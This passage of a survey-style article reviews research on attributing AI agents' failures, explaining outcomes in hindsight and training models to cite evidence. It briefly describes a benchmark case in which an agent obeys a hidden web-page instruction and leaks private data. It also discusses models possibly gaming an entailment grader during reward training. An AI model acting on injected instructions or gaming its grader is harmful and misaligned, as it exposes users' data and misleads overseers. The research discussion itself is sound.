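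The models also had trouble ignoring unhelpful evidence. Removing the alerts based on traces often improved their answers. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to focus too much on the calls described in them. But removing the alerts based on measurements usually lowered the models' accuracy in locating the fault by about 7 to 15 percentage points.

### Who erred, and at which step

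Developers also need to know why teams of AI agents fail. In one case, an agent's program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The possible causes are the agents and the steps of the run, and the evidence is the log.

Most work on this problem starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. For each run, experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. Under this rule, the error must have been necessary for the failure, but nobody repeats the run to check.

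*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs. The step at fault is the one at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the first rule, the fault lies with the agent that invented the fact, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under the second, the fault lies with the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. A model that follows one rule can therefore lose points under the other for a good answer.

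#### The agent and the step

Chen and colleagues report that the original study's models named the right agent on Who&When about half the time, but the right step only 12.5% to 13.5% of the time. On TraceElephant, a model that could look through the full record named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%.

Some gap is to be expected, because a run has far more steps than agents. The agent teams in TraceElephant called their models 20 to 30 times per run on average, so a random guess at the step would be right only a few percent of the time. People also found the step harder to identify. Before discussing the cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed less on the step (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect) than on the agent (0.72).

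Missing evidence explains part of the difficulty. The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. When Chen and colleagues removed such information from their own records, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent responsible for the failure and from 30% to 17% at identifying the step where it went wrong. Letting the model rerun the agents from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

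Newer results are better. Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, uses Jev, a model that chooses between given options and reports a probability for each. Jev first classifies how each agent used the information it received, then picks the decisive step. They tested BLADE on Who&When and on its successor, Who&When Pro, whose errors were planted deliberately.

| Failed runs | Errors | Right agent | Right step |
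|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Pro, DyLAN | planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Pro, MetaGPT | planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain on Who&When appeared without the new method. When Jev read the whole log and answered, it identified the right step in 24.1% of the hand-built team's runs and 50.0% of the others. Both figures are well above the original 12.5% to 13.5%, even though Jev was not given the correct answer to the team's task. This suggests the weakness is not fixed, though a newer model may have seen the Who&When labels in training, because they have been public since 2025.

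In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, a progress record exposed most of the planted errors because it kept a copy of each original instruction. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted error was the only instruction that differed from its copy. Guo and colleagues deleted this record before testing, but a method with access to it could have scored 78% by comparing instructions with their copies, without analyzing why the run failed.

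Longer runs remain harder to diagnose. In the same Magentic-One runs, BLADE found the decisive step 78.8% of the time when the agents took four to seven steps, and 56.1% when they took more. Early errors were also harder to find in one team's runs on TraceElephant. A model found 8% of the errors in the first third of those runs and 52% of those in the last third, probably because early planning mistakes have no visible effect until much later.

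### When experts blame different steps

All these scores assume that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had three experts read 289 failed runs and mark every step that helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept them starting by writing a program.

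The researchers turned the marks into a ranking, with the steps that most experts had marked at the top. Each model then analyzed every run three times, and the number of times it marked a step gave its own ranking. They compared the two rankings by NDCG over the top five steps:

| | Long runs (33 steps on average) | Short runs (8 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
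| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |

In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from flawed benchmarks rather than weak models. The results partly support this, since a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct will mark some defensible answers wrong, and every model in the table did much better than chance.

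But the conclusion goes too far. NDCG gives partial credit, so it produces higher scores than a test that requires the exact step. The researchers also didn't score one expert against the other two, so it's unclear whether 0.44 is close to human performance. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which deliberately gave the experts no shared definition of a cause. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had a definition to follow, agreed fairly well on a single step.

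The ranking also puts a step first if all three experts flagged a problem with it, which may reflect how obvious the mistake was rather than how much it mattered. A subtle mistake that made the run fail could rank last because only one expert flagged it. The ranking is still useful to a developer who has to decide what to check first. Combining one analysis each from GPT-4.1, GPT-oss and Claude raised the score on long runs to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three analyses from Claude alone, so different models seem to detect different mistakes.

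*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to rank the parts of a long run by how much they contributed. Its benchmark has more than 1,300 runs and covers successful actions, refusals and unsafe actions. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction, makes a plan based on it and then sends out private data. A method has to rank everything that came before the final action. The reference names one root cause, here the web page, and for some unsafe actions it adds a chain of contributing steps, such as the plan. The chain lists those steps in the order they happened, so even this benchmark has no reference for which of them mattered more.

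## Explaining diagnoses, markets and public events after the fact

An engineer who plants a fault in a test system knows the cause of the failure, but people have to infer the cause of a patient's swollen finger or a sudden jump in the odds of an interest-rate rise. They can't check their answer by rerunning the patient's week or the market's day with one event removed. Researchers can therefore only compare a model's explanation with a reconstruction, which may be wrong and may have been written by another language model.

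### Recovering the events behind an outcome

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) produced such reconstructions for 345 questions about public events, for example whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users. Every question already had an answer, but the agent was given a simulated date, normally halfway between the opening of the question and its outcome, and could search only articles from before that date. It then gave its answer with a probability, its sources and, in some settings, a graph of dated events with causal links between them.

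Other agents built the reference after the outcome was known. One collected articles and wrote an account explaining the outcome. Another turned the account into a graph and rated each event from 0 to 1 on its impact on the outcome and on the agent's confidence in that impact. An event's score is the product of the two ratings, and the five highest-scoring events are the *key events*.

This ranking mixes how much an event mattered with how sure the agent was. An event with an impact of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.54, so it ranks below an event with an impact of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.8, which scores 0.56.

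*Key-event recall* measures how many of these events the forecasting agent put in its own graph:

$$\text{key-event recall} = \frac{\text{key events that match an event in the agent's graph}}{\text{key events}}$$

Two events match if their descriptions share enough words and their dates are no more than seven days apart. Suppose a key event is that a company reported on March 3 that its growth had slowed. An agent that lists the report but dates it March 12 gets no credit, and one that gives the right date but writes "fewer people signed up" may get none either. The order of the agent's events doesn't affect the score.

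The June 2026 results cover six models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT families on 120 of the questions. Chi and colleagues left out questions that had opened before a model's training data ended, since the model might remember what happened. Leaving them out lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without any sources from 69.2% to 52.7%.

| What the agent could use | Correct answers | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|
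| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search, no graph | 68.8% | not defined |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search and graph, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| Live web access | 88.8% | 10.5% |

These figures suggest that the agents were much better at answering questions than at explaining outcomes. With search and a graph, they answered nearly two-thirds of the questions correctly but found, on average, only about 0.5 of the five key events. Live web access raised accuracy by 24 percentage points but recall by less than one point. Recall was low for every model family, and the highest with search and a graph was 13.7%, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

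But much of this gap may have little to do with explanation, because the matching rule misses some events that the agents did find. When Chi and colleagues matched descriptions by meaning instead of wording, recall with search and a graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2%, with the seven-day limit still in place.

The agents were also forecasting. Halfway to the outcome, some key events may not have happened yet, and an agent could match those only by predicting them to within a week. Moving the date to the day before the outcome raised recall to 14.4%, or 19.6% when events were matched by meaning. Timing therefore explains part of the shortfall, but the agents still missed about four in five key events when most of them must already have happened. With live web access, an agent could probably look up the answer, and then it had no reason to find out why it happened.

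The reference is also unreliable. Human annotators checked 492 of its events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and couldn't settle the other 8.7%. Some of the rejected events appeared to be invented, and an agent is right to leave out an event that never happened. The annotators also did not check every impact score, although those scores determine which five events count.

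Market prices offer a rough check on the scores. For questions with a prediction market, the supposed direction of an event's impact matched price movements around that time in 59.7% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Chi and colleagues point out that markets often react before an event's official date, so the true agreement may be higher.

Agents that answered correctly had only slightly higher recall (10.8%) than agents that answered wrongly (8.0%). The gap was larger in the share of their sources that also appeared in the reference, which was 62.6% for correct answers and 48.0% for wrong ones. A better test of explanation would tell the agent the outcome, ask for the five events that mattered most and give people the same task.

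### Recognizing evidence in a finished case

Ling's October 2026 clinical study comes closer to that test. It compares hindsight, where the model ranks the facts of a complete case, with foresight, where the model starts with only the patient's first complaint and asks for one piece of information at a time. A fresh call to the model then makes a diagnosis from the facts each method produced. The diagnosis was right in 73.5% of cases with the top three hindsight facts, compared with 33.1% after three foresight questions.

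(The main text names GPT-5.5 as the main model. The appendix, which gives the prompts and settings, instead names DeepSeek V3.2 and describes GPT-5.5 as the grader.)

In one case, a 22-year-old man had pain and swelling in his right ring finger for two days. The model asked six questions and learned that the swelling was getting worse, that the joint nearest the fingertip was tender, and that an X-ray showed swollen soft tissue. It also learned his blood pressure. It diagnosed an infected joint. Given the full record, the model ranked two other facts first: the finger had caught in another player's jersey, and he could not bend that joint. Those two facts were enough for the right diagnosis, a torn tendon known as jersey finger.

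#### Better facts or a better order

Part of the gap arises because only 58.7% of the questions returned a new fact, so three questions yielded 2.09 facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts in each case, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.0%. The number of facts therefore accounts for about 10 of the 40 points.

Ling then separated the choice of facts from their order in 100 cases. The model made a diagnosis after each of six facts, and the score is the average accuracy over these six steps.

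| Facts given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Facts it had asked for, in the original order | 34.3% |
| The same facts, reranked | 43.7% |
| Facts chosen in hindsight, best first | 70.3% |
| The same hindsight facts, in reverse | 44.3% |

Reranking the facts the model had requested added 9.3 points, and replacing them with the hindsight facts added another 26.7. So the choice of facts mattered more than their order, at least when few of the requested facts were useful. In the jersey-finger case, reordering the four facts would not have revealed how the injury happened.

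Order mattered much more within the hindsight set, where reversing the list led to a 26-point drop. This is good evidence that the model's ranking was informative, because reversing an arbitrary order would have made no difference on average.

An intervention supports the same conclusion. Ling took cases in which the foresight diagnosis was wrong and added one fact that the model had not yet seen. Adding the fact ranked first in hindsight corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case. The advantage was 24.8 points for the fact ranked second and 10.3 for the fact ranked third. On average, then, higher-ranked facts helped more, as their ranks implied. However, the comparison covers only 33 cases, and the ranking could still be wrong in many individual cases.

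#### What the model was recognizing

These results suggest that models can recognize decisive evidence once they see it, and that much of their difficulty is knowing what to look for. The pattern is probably not specific to one model. On 59 shared cases, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 also did better in hindsight than in foresight, although the gap for one of the four models could be due to chance.

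The simulation may exaggerate the gap because a simple program answered the model's questions by matching each one to a fact in the record, mostly by shared words. When the model asked for blood tests in the jersey-finger case, the program returned the blood pressure reading. A doctor questioning a real patient or laboratory would rarely get such a mismatched answer. Letting the model choose from a menu of 103 kinds of information did not help, but those choices went through the same program.

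The reference ranking also came from the model itself. Ling used only cases that the model had already solved from the full record, so the right diagnosis probably guided its choice of facts. The same model then had to reach that diagnosis from those facts. The 73.5% therefore shows that three facts were often enough for this model, but not that a doctor would have picked the same three or ranked them in the same order.

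Still, the contrast with WorldReasoner is informative. A patient's record is a short list of facts that someone has already judged worth recording, whereas the causes of a public event are scattered over many articles. A model that chooses well from the record could therefore be poor at finding causes in the news.

### Which news moved the market

Prediction markets offer a more direct test of hindsight, because the outcome is a visible change in price. On markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models work out which news story accounted for each price change.

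The model receives the prices before and after a move, along with up to 30 news articles from the preceding days. It divides a probability of 1 among the articles and the option that none of them was responsible, and these probabilities rank the articles. The method assumes that a single event drove each move, so a score of 0.95 means that the model assigns a 95% probability to that article being the right one, not that the article accounts for 95% of the change.

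Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the model's explanation seems sound. A contract asked whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025. The contract's price rose from 0.690 to 0.844, and the model scored an article 0.95 for reporting that the bank would weigh the pros and cons of an increase. The article appeared before the price rose, concerned the same decision and suggested that an increase was more likely.

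Another explanation looks spurious because the model seems to have treated an article's shared topic as evidence of a cause. A contract on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article saying that Ethereum was trading flat. It often chose the same article to explain moves in other Ethereum contracts, whichever way they went. News that the price has barely changed is a poor explanation for a move in either direction, although a single event can move two such contracts in opposite directions if one is a bet on a high price and the other on a low one.

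No labels show how common each kind of case is, and the models' results differ widely. Qwen3.5-397B attributed 11.9% of moves to news, while the smaller Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8%. The larger model may make fewer false attributions, or it may miss real causes.

Yu and colleagues also tested the attributions indirectly, by training a forecasting model on them. The forecasting model predicted price moves better when the hindsight model chose the article. On the Kalshi moves with a news cause, it got the direction right 89.4% of the time, compared with 84.5% when a model without access to the price move chose the article. This is weak evidence that the articles caused the moves. The hindsight model was given the direction of each move, so it could pick an article that suggested that direction and thereby reveal it to the forecasting model.

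#### Judging importance before the price moves

*Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) gets around the lack of labels by using invented news. Professional analysts made up 82 plausible developments at real companies in the semiconductor supply chain. They labeled each for whether it was new, how important it was for the company's value (none, low, medium or high) and whether its effect was positive, negative, neutral or unclear. Agents then had to find and judge these stories among real articles and old company documents. The table gives the best July 2026 result for each of five of the model families.

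| Agent | New or not | Importance | Direction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 70.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.3% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.3% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 39.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 68.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 47.6% | 40.2% | 43.9% | 22.0% |

Averaged over all 14 agents, importance was the hardest label, at 49.0%, followed by direction at 54.0% and newness at 65.2%. Newness is easier to guess because it has only two options, while importance and direction have four each. So the models often noticed a piece of evidence but misjudged its importance, and ranking evidence requires judging importance correctly.

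Some of the agents' errors are clear. One company had forecast a profit margin of "around 20%", and the invented article changed this to "up to 20%", making the estimate a maximum. Eleven of the 14 agents called the article old news, and none got all three labels right. In another case, all 14 called a revenue forecast positive because the headline compared it with the previous year, although it implied a fall of at least 9% from the previous quarter.

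Other errors may be differences of opinion. Harris accepts that other professionals could reasonably have chosen different labels, and importance labels probably leave the most room for disagreement. The test has no score for a second analyst, so it's unclear how far 62.2% is from what a person would achieve.

### Causes that the data cannot show

Sometimes the right explanation is that the evidence doesn't reveal a cause. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) audited whether models' explanations of data from people's phones reflect this. The researchers took records of activity, sleep and mood from three studies of US college students. They picked days on which a student's figure was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average, then asked three small models what might have caused the drop.

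The models wrote 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each one with 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named a cause that the data did not support or inferred a state of mind. The share of "yes" answers is the explanation's overreach score.

A simple request for an explanation produced average scores of 0.14 to 0.17, depending on the study, or a little over two problems per explanation. The most common problem was an unsupported cause. The models usually described the drop correctly and kept events in the right order, but they attributed the drop to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal, which the sensors had not measured.

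Some of these drops may have had no particular cause. If a student's figures vary randomly and follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls that far below average. But the models were asked what may have caused the drop, which invited them to speculate.

#### Whether more evidence helped

Zhu and colleagues gave the models three sets of evidence about the same day. The smallest contained only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signs of interaction, such as calls and phone use, and the largest added context, such as location or an academic calendar. The table compares the average overreach scores for the smallest and largest sets.

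| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.123 → 0.016 | 0.131 → 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175 → 0.159 | 0.177 → 0.144 | 0.169 → 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211 → 0.223 | 0.193 → 0.215 | 0.194 → 0.200 |
| **Average** | 0.170 → 0.168 | 0.164 → 0.125 | 0.165 → 0.102 |

On average, more evidence reduced overreach in two of the three studies and made no difference in the other. The reduction came from Llama and Qwen, while GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with more evidence in all three. Llama's very low overreach scores may reflect fewer explanations rather than better ones, because an answer that describes the day without offering a cause gets a perfect score.

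Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can supply material for an explanation without showing that the explanation is true. In StudentLife, the only study where more evidence did not help on average, the context included the students' classes and deadlines. A noisy neighbor may have caused a student's bad night even when a deadline the next day seems to explain it.

Telling the models to stay within the evidence and admit what was missing worked better for GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by about 60%, than for Qwen, whose scores fell by 6% to 18%. Cautious wording alone did not prevent overreach. Zhu and colleagues argue that even "may suggest stress" goes too far if the record contains no evidence of stress.

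The size of these effects depends on Claude's grading, and the accuracy of that grading is uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, but that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with Claude. The three models that wrote the explanations were also small, so the audit can't show how often a frontier model would make the same mistake.

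## Computing the ranking and training models to give it

Researchers can use *context attribution* to measure from the outside how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Instructing a model to stay within the evidence doesn't give it this information, but researchers can use the measurements to train it, in the hope that its own citations and explanations become more accurate.

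### Computing the ranking

#### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest method ranks each evidence item by its removal score from the fourth section, which is how far the probability of the model's answer falls when that item alone is deleted.

Measuring the change in probability detects effects that a yes-or-no test misses. If deleting the card balances lowers the probability of "reject" from 95% to 70%, the balances score 0.25, even though the model still rejects the applicant. But the program needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

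Deleting each sentence in turn takes 37 model calls for a document of 36 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests approximations that need less compute, such as running the deletions on a smaller model. Smaller substitutes produce scores that match the original model's less closely.

Leave-one-out also assumes that nothing else in the input can replace the deleted item, so it underrates repeated evidence.

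#### A linear model of random removals

*ContextCite* deletes many items at once. For each run, it keeps a random subset of the sentences and records the log-odds of the original response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the response's probability. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\text{log-odds} \approx b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the run kept sentence $i$ and 0 if it did not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

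In the duplicate case from the fourth section, sentences A and B both identify the band behind "Telos" as Forevermore, and C gives the place where Forevermore formed. Suppose a model's log-odds of rejecting the claim are 4 (a probability of 98%) if it has C and at least one of A and B, and −4 (2%) otherwise. Three sentences have only eight subsets, so the example can use all of them.

| Sentences kept | Measured log-odds | Linear model's prediction |
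|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 0 |
| A, B | −4 | −2 |
| A | −4 | −4 |
| B | −4 | −4 |
| None | −4 | −6 |

The log-odds average 0 in the four runs with A and −2 in the four without it, so A's weight is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for B and 6 for C. The best-fitting model is −6 + 2A + 2B + 6C. Leave-one-out would give C a score of 8 and A and B scores of 0.

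So the linear model gives the duplicates some credit. But in the run with C alone, it predicts a probability of 50% when the true figure is 2%, because a sum of separate effects can't represent the fact that C is useless without A or B.

Real documents have too many subsets to try them all. In one of *ContextCite*'s examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and the method uses 32 runs. Ordinary fitting can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so *ContextCite* uses LASSO, which sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, as in the Antarctica example, where two account for most of the response. If dozens of sentences each contributed a little, 32 runs would probably be too few.

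#### Learned weights on attention

Both methods need new model calls for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which avoids this by using weights the model already computes. As a language model writes each word, components called attention heads assign these weights to the earlier text, and the weights affect how much information the model takes from each part.

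Some attention heads are much better guides to the relevant evidence than others. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, answered a question about a football kicker's field goals, one head put high weight on the three distances in the report, "27", "21" and "25", while two others put high weight on text unrelated to the question. Averaging all the heads would mix the useful weights with the irrelevant ones.

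AT2 therefore learns how far to trust each head. It makes random removals on a set of training examples and finds the coefficients that best predict their effects. The score of a new item $s$ is then

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$ while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_h$ is that head's coefficient. After training, a new case needs no further removals. The method assumes that a head that is informative in one case is informative in others, and it requires access to the model's internals.

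AT2 can also rank the sentences of a model's step-by-step reasoning by their effect on the final answer. This could help a reader who has pages of reasoning and a one-line conclusion.

#### Testing the scores by removal

*ContextCite* and AT2 both aim to measure dependence, so their developers test them with further removals. In one test, they delete the highest-scoring items and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. In another, they delete random sets of items and compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 does about as well on these tests as methods that remove items for every new case, and is several times faster.

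Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting each item, so no method can beat it when the test deletes only one item, and faster methods can only approximate its results.

Removal tests are also harder to interpret because, after a deletion, the model may shift its attention to text it had ignored before. Huang and Chan therefore run the tests both with the model recalculating its attention and with the attention weights fixed at their original values. The fixed version seems closer to what the model used the first time, since the model can't shift its attention to a duplicate of the deleted text.

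#### Jevidence

In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues introduced Jevidence for System One models. These models, like Jev in the seventh section, choose between given options without writing text. Jevidence works like AT2, with two main differences. It learns from leave-one-out drops instead of random removals, and it reads the attention at several positions just before the answer instead of only the last one.

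The second change matters more. In a step-by-step comparison averaged over eight models, switching to the earlier positions raised the share of questions with correct evidence ranked first from 63.1% to 83.5%.

| Method | Extra model calls per new case | Model calls for training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per item | None | Nothing can replace a deleted item |
| *ContextCite* | 32 to 128 | None | Effects add up, and few items matter |
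| AT2 | None | About 1.4 million | The same heads are informative in every case |
| Jevidence | None | About 420,000 | The same heads are informative in every case |

The training figures are calculated from Cheng and colleagues' set of 44,747 questions. Jevidence must be trained separately for each new model, and each training run takes about as many calls as running leave-one-out on 11,500 documents of 37 sentences each. Jevidence therefore suits a lender with a steady stream of applications better than an auditor with one disputed case.

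Cheng and colleagues tested the methods on the seven human-marked datasets from the second section, whose 3,279 questions cover contracts, financial reports, medical trials, scientific claims, government guidance and general reading. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked.

| Model | Jevidence | *ContextCite*, 128 runs | Leave-one-out | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
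| Gemma 4 31B | 88.9% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned for decisions | 90.3% | 86.4% | 78.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 89.0% | 74.6% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, tuned | 89.4% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 77.9% | 81.2% | 73.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, tuned | 85.1% | 87.1% | 80.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.8% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, tuned | 88.8% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 76.2% |

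A random ranking scores 9.9%, and ranking passages by the words they share with the question scores 39.2%. Jevidence scores highest on six of the eight models and adds 2% to 7% to the model's decision time. Leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and *ContextCite* takes 68 to 88 times as long.

The results seem to generalize fairly well. The typical training document had only four passages, compared with 36 in the test, and Jevidence still beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models. But its score can change sharply with the number of earlier positions it reads. On the financial reports, with the tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 69.3% when it read eight positions and 93.5% when it read seven. Cheng and colleagues had chosen eight on separate validation questions, so a user who chose the number the same way could easily get the worse setting too.

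Jevidence is also better at finding one good passage than at finding them all. With the larger tuned Gemma model, its top five contained 85.0% of the marked passages, even though the average question had only 2.4. Because the marked passages aren't ranked, the benchmark can't show whether Jevidence puts the most important one first.

#### Human marks and dependence

Jevidence can beat leave-one-out, the method it learned from, because the benchmark measures support, as Cheng and colleagues intended. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 5 percentage points, Jevidence led by only 1.2 points with the larger tuned Gemma model and 4.6 with the untuned version. On the other questions it led by 20 to 42 points. Some of these had duplicate evidence, which leave-one-out misses. In others the model didn't need the document to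 reach its answer. There, a method that points to the marked passage correctly identifies support for the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on that passage.

The difference is clearer in another experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a proposed figure was the correct answer to a question about a financial report. When they sometimes replaced the figure with the letter "x", Jevidence still found the marked evidence about as often, but leave-one-out did much worse. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that Jevidence is more robust. But a model can reject "x" as a financial figure without using the report. In that case, a leave-one-out result showing that no passage mattered would be correct.

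Jevidence still put marked evidence first 85.1% of the time on the 578 questions that the untuned Gemma 4 12B got wrong. That would help someone correct the answer, but someone who wants to know why the model got it wrong might instead need the passage that led to the error.

AT2's low scores should also be interpreted with care. AT2 was designed to use attention from while a model generates a response. These models don't generate one, so Cheng and colleagues applied AT2 only to attention at the final position of the prompt. Their benchmark therefore isn't evidence against AT2's good results on removal tests.

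### Training models to cite evidence

A developer who wants the model itself to give good evidence can reward it for doing so. The search agents in the fifth section received no reward for accurate citations, and their citations did not improve. More recent training methods include evidence in the reward.

#### Rewarding support

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, published such a method in March 2026. Their main task is to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records. The model lists five diagnoses in order, with its reasoning, and receives a reward with three parts:

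$$\text{reward} = \text{format} + \text{correctness} + 2 \times \frac{\text{grounding} + 1}{2}$$

The format score is 1 if a program can read the answer and 0 if it can't. Correctness is the share of diagnoses that match the reference. For grounding, an entailment model computes, for each section of the patient's record, the probability that the section implies the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The method keeps the result furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.

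Suppose one answer gets three of five diagnoses right and has a grounding score of 0.6, for a reward of 1 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 3.2. Another gets all five right but has a grounding score of −0.2, for a reward of 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. The model writes several answers to each case, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Here training would favor the first answer, which is less accurate but has better-supported reasoning.

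Tamo and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table shows, for 1,000 new cases, the F1 score of the top three diagnoses and the share of correct diagnoses that the record supported.

| Model | F1: untrained | Fine-tuned | *EvidenceRL* | Supported: untrained | Fine-tuned | *EvidenceRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 72.5% | 67.0% | 87.5% |
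| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 56.6% | 61.4% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2 | 39.9 | 46.8 | 66.0% | 47.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2 | 36.6 | 54.9 | 63.1% | 45.7% | 69.0% |

Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate but lowered both scores for all three Gemma models. Tamo and colleagues conclude that a model trained by imitation learns what a well-cited answer looks like but not how evidence relates to a diagnosis. *EvidenceRL* raised both scores for every model, although the gains for the larger Gemma models were modest.

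When Tamo and colleagues removed the reward for grounding and rewarded only format and correctness, F1 was 3 to 5 points higher on the three models they tried. Grounding still improved slightly over the untrained models, but much less than with the full reward. Another method, which trained models to prefer well-supported answers without checking whether they were correct, gave a higher share of supported diagnoses than *EvidenceRL* on three of the five models, but its diagnoses were less accurate on all five.

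#### Satisfying the grader

Tamo and colleagues call the share of supported diagnoses "faithfulness", but it measures whether the record supports each diagnosis. A model could get a high grounding score by restating a section of the record, even if it had reached the diagnosis some other way. Keeping only the strongest result makes it easier to get a high score this way, because support from one section can hide weaker contradictions in other sections.

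To check whether the models had learned quirks of the grader, the researchers rescored the answers with a different entailment model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for every model, by 1 to 16 percentage points, compared with 5 to 30 under the original grader. The second grader had no medical training, which may explain part of the difference, but some of the original gain may also be specific to the grader that gave the rewards. The correctness reward was more reliable. A separate language model confirmed 98.0% of the diagnoses it counted as correct for trained models and 97.2% for untrained ones, so training had not taught the models to exploit it.

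*EvidenceRL* also worked on questions from the US bar exam. Llama 3.1 8B's share of supported correct answers rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a gain within the margin of error. Tamo and colleagues used a separate training set for each field, so the results show that the method works in both but don't show whether a model trained on heart cases would also cite legal evidence better.

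#### Rewarding dependence

*SelfCite* (2025) instead describes a reward based on how much a statement depends on the text it cites. An 8-billion-parameter model proposes several citations for a statement. A program removes text from the context, measures how the statement's probability changes, and scores the citations by that change. Training then makes the model more likely to produce higher-scoring citations, without human labels or a stronger teacher model.

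Citations that merely look good are less likely to earn this reward, because a passage earns little if removing it changes nothing. But the reward probably shares leave-one-out's weakness with duplicates. If several passages state the same fact, removing one may change little, so the model could learn to avoid citing well-documented facts.

### Training models to predict their own behavior

A model's explanation can involve more than which passage it used. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to find and test explanations of odd behavior in ordinary use.

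#### How experiments produce labels

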